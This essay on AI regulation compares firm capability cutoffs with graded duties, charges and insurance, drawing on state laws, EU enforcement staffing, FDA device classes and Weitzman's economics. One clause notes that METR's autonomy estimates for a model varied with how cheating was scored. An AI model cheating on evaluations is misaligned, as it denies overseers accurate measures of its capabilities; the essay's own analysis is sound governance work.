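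California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act share most of their definitions. SB 53, as published in the legal database Counsel Stack, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

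| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties | general-purpose models, roughly above 10²³ FLOP | foundation models above 10²⁶ | as in California | as in California |
| Heavier duties | models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated ones | developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | as in California | as in California |
| Content of the heavier duties | evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity | public safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | as in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | as in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement |
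| Time to report a serious incident | "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | the AI Office can evaluate a model | no required audit | no required audit | independent audit every year from 2028 |

The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the European duties. The New York entries come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, which says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in New York and California as identical, so a company can largely prepare them once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the mandatory audit the most significant difference among the three state laws.

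Classification under these laws takes almost no work, because a developer knows its revenue and has good records of its computation. Borderline cases are harder. All three states use the same limit, and the California and Illinois texts count computation used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Aguirre's rule for models trained on another model's output would be harder to audit, especially if a developer had bought the data from someone else. The appendices to Keep the Future Human trace the computation back to the last point where a person made a significant change.

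The revenue test measures a company's ability to pay, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with small revenues and a model trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it would need no safety framework and, in Illinois, no audit.

Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks once a year whether a developer has followed the law's requirements, including the developer's own safety framework, for all its large models together. A developer that doubles the number of models it releases still needs one audit, although a longer one. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Much of the work moves from the state to private firms, but the state still has to read the reports. Each developer also sets its own thresholds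 for dangerous capabilities, and Caputo and colleagues warn that such differences between companies make it difficult to compare their risks or judge which precautions work.

Illinois also limits duplicate work. If its emergency management agency finds that a federal law imposes equivalent duties, including independent audits, a developer can comply with the state law by following the federal one.

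### How many models, and how many staff

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in a list that runs to mid-2025. They came from 12 companies, and OpenAI made 8 of them. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level. Its estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so outsiders have trouble applying even a limit on computation. A regulator with the developers' own records would apply it much more accurately.

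Only two models on that list, from xAI and Anthropic, were above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that at least 324 models were above 10²³ FLOP, although some of those probably fall outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP therefore covers roughly ten times as many models.

The number of models above any fixed line should grow quickly.

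| Forecast | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, start of 2027 (Epoch AI) | about 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, end of 2028 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, by 2030 (Epoch AI) | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, end of 2028 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) | 165 | 103 to 306 |

Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and extrapolate earlier trends. Epoch's ranges come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario, while the other forecast gives 90% intervals. Neither includes an estimate of how many of these models would be strong on all three properties.

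A regulator could keep its workload steady by raising the cutoff as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. But such a rule would stop covering a model once someone else trained a much larger one, even if the first model was as dangerous as before.

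The EU's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, said about 35 people worked on enforcement, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, says the work will probably need more than 150 people and that EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff.

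The EU has about one enforcement official for each model on Epoch's 2025 list. If all 38 new posts went to enforcement and 165 models were above the line by the end of 2028, each official would have more than two models. These ratios are rough because not every model reaches the European market. In the invented example, 35 people would be just enough for the "and" rule at p = 0.2 and far too few in the other three cases.

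In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some to developers of advanced models about safety and others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. Like stopping after a failed test, this saves work because the office does the harder step only when the easier one has not settled the question. But a company could give good answers about a dangerous model and avoid an evaluation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the "simple" requests were less simple than their title suggested, so companies also have nontrivial work to do.

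Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In practice, that would turn a graded law into something closer to a cutoff. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Dagens PS, warns against spending all the enforcement staff's time on cybersecurity and loss of control, because the law covers a much wider range of risks. A graded regime with too few staff has to choose between focus and breadth, whatever the law requires.

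### What a check costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into line with the law and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's price. The estimate concerned products such as recruitment software, so it is a reasonable guide to what a tier for ordinary AI products might cost, but of little use for the largest models.

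Automated tests cost much less than training. In 2025 a team led from Princeton University ran nine models through nine benchmarks for AI agents. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a comment from Anthropic cited by Epoch. The $40,000 does not include the salaries of the people who built the tests and interpreted the results.

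Paying skilled people to do the test tasks for comparison is the larger expense, particularly for autonomy. If the autonomy threshold were 40 hours, testers would need tasks that take a person at least that long. A hundred such tasks, each done once by one person, would take at least 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The authority would pay for this once for each version of the test, however many systems it examined, so the cost per system would be low if it tested thousands and high if it tested a dozen. It would have to pay again when the tasks leaked to developers or became too easy.

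### Medical devices

The United States has graded medical devices by risk since 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes and has published the share of devices in each.

| Class | Examples | Share of devices | Before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | bandages, tongue depressors | 47% | usually no review |
| II | powered wheelchairs, infusion pumps | 43% | the maker usually shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |
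| III | pacemakers, artificial heart valves | 10% | the maker proves that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials |

In fiscal year 2025, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's standard fee for medical devices was $24,335 for a Class II clearance and $540,783 for a Class III approval, about 22 times as much. The agency handles roughly 3,000 clearances a year but only a few dozen entirely new approvals.

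Classifying a medical device takes little work because the FDA has already classified about 1,700 generic types. A company that makes a new wheelchair can look up its class without measuring anything. An AI authority could likewise classify types of system, such as robotic lawn mowers or spam filters, and test only the systems that fit no existing type. The FDA puts a new type of device in Class III unless its maker successfully argues for a lower class, so the burden of uncertainty falls on the maker. This approach would help less with general-purpose AI, since one model can serve as a tutor, a programmer and a clerk.

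The FDA's system for medical devices is manageable because only 10% of devices are in the top class, Class III. With p = 0.2, RT-2 and RT-3 together hold a similar share of AI systems, 104 of 1,000. With p = 0.8, they hold 896. The FDA can move a type of device to a lower class once experience shows that lighter controls are enough. An AI authority could do the same, but it would need a record of safe use, which the newest systems will not have.

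The FDA also has long experience with changes after approval. The maker of a Class II device needs a new clearance only if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the maker decides this first, much as developers will in Illinois. Since 2022 the law has also let manufacturers get advance approval for a plan of future changes, which suits software that its maker keeps retraining. An AI developer and its regulator could similarly agree beforehand which updates are routine and which need new tests.

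When regulators clear a medical device because it is equivalent to an earlier one, which may itself have been cleared the same way, small differences can add up without anyone reviewing the total. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended replacing this procedure, partly because it was never designed to show that a device is safe and effective. An AI authority that compared each update only with the previous version could miss a gradual rise in autonomy in the same way, so it would have to compare each version with the last one that went through a full review.

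## When is a firm line better than a graded burden, and can the two be combined?

A narrow ban needs fewer staff while strong systems are rare, and errors in testing do less damage under a graded burden. These advantages alone don't determine which design prevents more harm for what it costs developers. Economists have studied the same question for pollution since the 1970s, comparing a cap on each factory's emissions with a charge for every tonne emitted.

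### Limits and charges under uncertainty

The economist Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a limit and a charge are equivalent if the authority knows all the costs and benefits. It can order the best amount or set the charge at which firms would choose that amount themselves. The two differ when the authority is unsure what restraint costs the firms. A limit then fixes the amount of restraint whatever it costs, while a charge fixes what firms will spend on the last unit of restraint and lets them choose the amount.

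In AI regulation, a cutoff works like the limit and a graded burden works like the charge. Suppose several companies each plan an agent with an autonomy of 0.9. Giving up autonomy costs the average company $10 million per tenth at first, and this rate rises by $4 million with every tenth it gives up. The rate is $4 million higher throughout for half of the companies and $4 million lower for the other half, but the regulator knows only the average. Suppose the best cut for the average company is two tenths, where the rate is $18 million. Under a cutoff of 0.7, every company goes down to 0.7. Under a charge of $18 million per tenth, companies with high costs stop at 0.8 and companies with low costs go down to 0.6.

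Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of the charge over the limit:

Δ ≈ σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost (16 in the example), and C″ is how fast the marginal cost rises as the cut deepens (4). The marginal benefit is the harm that each further cut prevents, and B″ is how fast it changes. B″ is negative because the first cuts prevent the most harm. If each tenth of autonomy causes $b million more harm than the tenth below it, B″ is −b and the formula comes to 2 − b/2.

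| Rise in harm from one tenth to the next | Advantage of the charge, per company |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.5 million |
| $4 million | none |
| $12 million | −$4 million |

A limit therefore does better than a charge when marginal harm rises faster than marginal cost. If marginal harm rises steeply, the extra caution of a company that goes down to 0.6 doesn't make up for the extra danger from one that stays at 0.8. If it rises slowly, the two nearly cancel, and the charge saves money because most of the restraint comes from companies that can do it cheaply.

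In the formula, the charge's disadvantage grows without limit if harm rises very steeply or marginal cost is almost constant, while its advantage becomes very large only under a narrow set of conditions. Weitzman concludes that planners who are unsure of the harm and cost curves may prefer limits, because limits avoid the worst mistakes. He derives the formula for small uncertainties around the best amount, so it is at most a rough guide to a catastrophe.

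Uncertainty about harm doesn't affect the choice between a firm line and a charge unless it is correlated with uncertainty about cost. For AI it probably is, because a more capable agent can do more damage and is also worth more to customers, so its maker loses more by restraining it. A charge then leads to less restraint at the companies that need it most. In the top row of the table, suppose that each tenth does $2 million more harm at high-cost companies and $2 million less at low-cost ones. The charge's advantage of $1.5 million then becomes a disadvantage of $0.5 million.

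Kang (2026) reaches a similar result for goods whose use harms other people. If a regulator doesn't know how demand for the good relates to the harm it does, and judges each policy by its worst case, the best policy is a ceiling on quantity. If the regulator knows the direction of the relationship, a uniform tax can be best.

A charge also does better relative to a limit when it covers more companies with unrelated costs, because their deviations partly cancel and the cheapest restraint happens first. In the steep case, with the industry's overall cost curve unchanged, three such companies would eliminate the limit's $4 million advantage. But this works only if one company's restraint can substitute for another's, as cutting a tonne of sulphur from one chimney can substitute for cutting a tonne from the next. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a disaster, ten cautious developers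 wouldn't make up for one reckless developer, and the single-firm comparison applies to each of them.

### How steeply does the danger of AI rise?

The formulas for scoring the three properties mostly support a charge. Under the mean or the product, each extra tenth of autonomy adds the same amount of danger if the other two ratings stay fixed, so B″ is zero. The case for a cutoff depends on danger rising sharply around the threshold. Aguirre's claim that the triple intersection is uniquely dangerous amounts to saying that the danger curve has a kink there.

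Weitzman thought kinks were a good reason to use limits. His examples include the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. In such cases, he writes, it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices.

A kink in the harm is a much weaker reason for a firm line if nobody knows where the kink is. Suppose people lose control of a system once its autonomy passes some point between 0.5 and 0.9, and every point in that range is equally likely. Each 0.1 of autonomy in the range then adds a quarter of the total loss to the expected harm, so the expected harm rises in a straight line even though the real harm comes all at once. If the loss would be $72 million, each 0.1 adds $18 million, and the charge from the example does better than the cutoff.

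If the loss would be $72 billion, each tenth adds $18 billion, far more than any company in the example would lose by giving up that tenth. Either a charge that large or a ban would keep everyone below 0.5. The ban is simpler, since the authority needs to know only that the loss is enormous and doesn't have to collect $18 billion from anyone. But the ban has to start at 0.5, where the danger might begin, instead of at 0.7, where there is an even chance that it has begun. A very large possible loss is therefore a good reason to have a firm line, but a poor reason to draw it at "strong" on all three properties.

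### Rules and standards

Legislators also have to decide how much to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a legal scholar's economic analysis, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers work out before people act, from standards, whose content a court works out afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply.

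The better choice therefore depends on how often the same kind of case comes up. Suppose a precise rule costs $30 million to develop and $0.2 million to apply to each system, while a vague standard costs $3 million to write and $2 million to argue over each time. The rule costs $27 million more up front but saves $1.8 million per case, so it becomes cheaper after 15 cases.

Kaplow separates whether a law is a rule or a standard from how complicated it is. A complicated law can still be a rule if its content is fixed in advance, and a short phrase can be a standard. The proposals and scoring systems in the earlier sections include examples of all four combinations.

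| | Content settled in advance | Content settled case by case |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | a limit on computation | strict liability for "highly general, capable, and autonomous" systems |
| **Complicated** | the car industry's table for ASILs | a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is acceptable |

As published, the triple-intersection cutoff is a standard, though it looks like a simple rule. Nobody knows what "significant human oversight" means for a particular agent until an authority or a court decides. A numerical score with published tests would be closer to a rule, even though it is much more complicated. Kaplow's analysis suggests that this difference affects behaviour as well as legal fees, since people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires.

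His argument about frequency supports precise rules for the many ordinary systems and individual judgement for the few at the top. The FDA's system for medical devices works roughly like this. A bandage maker looks up its device's class, while the maker of an artificial heart valve has to show that its device is safe and effective. But a standard that courts apply only after the event is useless if the harm leaves nobody to sue. Requiring approval before training or release avoids this problem, because an authority judges each case before the developer acts. It also makes the authority's mistakes more serious, because it has to decide without seeing what the system does in use.

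### The case for a firm line

Aguirre wants a line mainly because the harm could be irreversible. In chapter nine of Keep the Future Human, he argues that waiting has an enormous advantage over rushing, because people can still build AGI once somebody has found a safe way to do it, and almost everyone will get the benefits, whereas rushing may leave no second attempt. He accepts that slower progress in medicine would be a real loss, borne by people who die in the meantime. The argument works best for a temporary line with a stated condition for lifting it. It also applies to any system that could do irreversible harm, including one like Q, which the triple-intersection ban allows.

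Rivals can also check a firm line more easily than a sliding scale, at least if the line concerns something they can observe. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Measuring how much seeps into the ground is close to impossible, but an inspector can easily see whether a mine has installed the required equipment. Charges are at a disadvantage when a pass-or-fail check is easy and continuous measurement is difficult.

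For AI, inspectors can check computation in this way, but the three properties are much harder to check. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how its staff scored cheating, and two governments that distrust each other would each prefer the scoring that suited them. Easy verification therefore supports a limit on computation more than a ban on systems with all three properties.

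A line also gives people a shared point to hold to. If American and Chinese developers both expect everyone to stop at the same place, others will notice when someone crosses it and can respond. A graded burden has no such place, so a government under pressure can cut a charge from $18 million to $17 million, and make a similar cut the next year, without anyone seeing a reason to object. The line doesn't have to be in exactly the right place to serve this purpose, as long as everybody recognises it. A rating of 0.7 on three scales would make a weak line, and a round number like 10²⁷ FLOP would make a somewhat better one.

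### What a line leaves unsolved

The line's arbitrary location is still a problem, however well people remember the line. P and a system rated (0.69, 1, 1) fall on opposite sides of the ban, and no theory of danger explains why the line should run between them. A safety margin moves the line outwards, but systems just on either side of it are still treated differently.

With a firm line, developers also know exactly which number to lobby against. *Regulation by prices, quantities, or both* (2006), a review of this literature, treats credible commitment and flexibility as aims that a regulator has to trade off. Weitzman adds that the outcome can depend on who controls the instrument. If a legislature sets limits and an agency sets charges, the charges are easier to adjust, but the agency is more likely to give in to special interests. Lines in law also move. The American government began to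 require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip and a few months later agreed to grant licences.

Technical progress can also put pressure on the line. As algorithms improve, leaving Aguirre's limit on computation unchanged would in effect relax it. In the appendices to Keep the Future Human, an international agency could lower the limit for that reason alone, but it would raise the limit only with something like provable guarantees of safety. This makes the line easier to defend, because a developer who wants the limit raised has to produce evidence.

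A simple ban also imposes no duties on developers of systems just below the cutoff, so Q's developer would not have to register, test or report anything. This is the easiest of the problems to fix, since the law can add other duties for those systems.

### Two company lines in 2026

Some AI companies have set firm limits for themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

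The change is good evidence that a line is fragile when only one company holds to it. It is weaker evidence that a line in law would be fragile, because a law would also bind the competitors Anthropic was worried about. It also doesn't favour graded burdens, since a company can weaken voluntary reports as easily as a voluntary pause, and outsiders would find a change to the reports harder to notice.

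OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for fields such as cybersecurity. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level, and two days later the company began releasing the model to selected organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

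OpenAI did apply its line to its own flagship product, but crossing the line led to restrictions, not a ban. The notch model predicts that a company will accept such a burden when it is small compared with the product's value, so OpenAI had little reason to keep Astra just under the threshold. We can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have classified Astra the same way if "Critical" had meant that it could never release the model. The orderly release also doesn't prove that the restrictions are strong enough, because that depends on how well they hold against people who try to get around them.

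OpenAI's threshold concerns one kind of dangerous ability, so it could catch a system like N, the narrow specialist in breaking into computer networks, which every version of the triple-intersection ban would miss.

### Limits and charges together

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed combining a fixed limit on pollution with a charge. The authority issues a fixed number of emission permits. A firm that needs to emit more can pay a charge instead of buying a permit, which puts a ceiling on the price of permits. A firm that emits less than its permits allow earns a subsidy, which puts a floor under the price. Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, restates their central argument that, because a pure limit and a pure charge are both special cases of the mixture, the best mixture can't be less efficient than either and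 is usually more efficient.

The charge for exceeding the limit, which Stranlund calls a safety valve, fits AI poorly because it would let a company build a prohibited system if it paid enough. Stranlund finds that as marginal harm gets steeper, the best mixture has more permits and a higher charge, and firms pay the charge less often. For a loss of control, a drafter would probably set the charge too high for anyone to pay, which would make it a ban.

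The subsidy is more useful because it rewards companies for going further than the limit requires. Charging them for the autonomy they keep below the limit has the same effect. In the example, the authority would set the limit slightly higher than before and charge companies for each tenth of autonomy they keep. The table shows the average gain per company over a plain limit at 0.7. The charge is treated as a transfer from companies to the state, so the gain is calculated only from lost product value and harm.

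| | Harm rises by $1 million per tenth | Harm rises by $12 million per tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Charge only | $1.5 million | −$4 million |
| Limit and charge | $1.6 million | $0.5 million |

If harm rises by $12 million per tenth, the best combination is a limit of about 0.73 and a charge of $15 million per tenth. Companies with high costs stop at the limit, while those with low costs go down to about 0.68 because that is cheaper than paying the charge. With only two types of company, this combination achieves the ideal result for both, but it would only come close if there were more types.

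These gains leave out the cost of running the scheme. The authority has to measure autonomy everywhere below the line as well as at it, and testing could easily use up the $0.5 million per company. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, observe that the elaborate schemes in this literature are "rarely used in practice". Simpler schemes can capture some of the benefit. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2020), in *Quantities with Prices*, find that a permit supply that responds to the permit price is more efficient than a pure limit or a pure charge when compliance costs are uncertain.

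### Four mixed designs for AI

**A ban with rising duties below it.** This design places duties on systems like Q, which would otherwise face none. It also shows the authority who is close to the line, as the notification band does for chips. Unlike a charge, duties such as audits take work on both sides, but they also produce information. In the earlier staffing example, tiers of duties needed 75 more staff than an "and" rule when strong properties were rare, and 87 more when they were common. That increase is proportionally large while strong properties are rare and modest once they are common.

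Rising duties reduce bunching only a little if the top step is still a ban. A company whose $100 million product would be illegal above 0.7 will still build just below 0.7, even if it has to file a report there. The duties also need to rise with the ratings themselves, not with the number of strong properties. Otherwise, a system like W will still jump from the bottom tier to the top.

A limit on computation can serve as a backstop to tests of the three properties. Those tests can fail, developers can influence them, and most need a finished system, whereas the limit applies before training starts. In the earlier example, an "and" rule missed a system rated 0.75 on every property 40% of the time. If half of such systems also exceeded the computation limit, and test errors were independent of computation, a law that banned systems caught by either rule would miss only 20%.

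The backstop adds little work for the authority because developers already keep the records. It mainly burdens harmless projects such as the large weather model, and exempting narrow models would bring back the dispute about what counts as narrow. It also misses dangerous systems that needed little computation, so it becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Aguirre's appendices would add international standards for systems between a lower threshold and the limit, which would cover part of that gap but require more inspections.

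A law could ban a system if either all three ratings reach 0.7 or their average reaches 0.85. Q has an average of 0.87, so the second condition covers it. If systems were spread evenly over all possible ratings, adding the second condition would raise the share banned only from 2.7% to about 2.9%, because most systems that meet it already meet the first.

The extra testing is also modest. An average of 0.85 is impossible if any rating is below 0.55, so the authority could still stop testing a system at its first rating below 0.55. But it would need numerical ratings instead of pass or fail, and companies could argue about the weights and the spacing of the scale, which the plain "and" rule avoids. An oracle that somebody could easily turn into an agent would be on the edge of the ban, and some people want to keep that kind of system.

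The average doesn't help with N, which scores only 0.70. To cover N, the law needs a trigger that ignores autonomy and generality, such as a test of whether a system can attack well-defended networks or help someone make a pathogen. Each such trigger needs its own specialists and test, and adds another chance of banning a harmless product because of a mistaken result.

A charge or insurance premium that grows with the risk score removes the problem of where to draw the line, since nothing special happens at any particular score. Compulsory insurance also lets insurers set the price. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, and it can raise premiums after an incident without waiting for a legislature. Both schemes need ratings for every system they cover, however harmless, so they give up the main saving of the "and" rule. Insurers would also start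 without a record of losses, so their early premiums would be guesses.

The more serious limit is that nobody can pay for a large enough disaster. Suppose a developer and its insurer together have $10 billion, and a system has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the expected payment is at most $100 million, so the premium reflects only about a hundredth of the expected harm. A state could charge the full $10 billion in advance, but it would itself have to estimate the 1% chance, and few developers could afford the bill.

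Insurance could therefore cover accidents that a developer and its insurer could pay for, including most of what a self-driving car or a trading bot might cause, while a ban would cover systems whose worst outcome is larger than anyone could pay for. Aguirre's strict liability already works partly like a charge, because a developer who expects to pay for any harm will count it as a cost. Requiring insurance would also stop a small company from building a dangerous system on the assumption that it could go bankrupt instead of paying for the harm. However, insurers could refuse cover, and for a new kind of system with no accident record, a refusal would have the same effect as a ban without any public authority being accountable for it.
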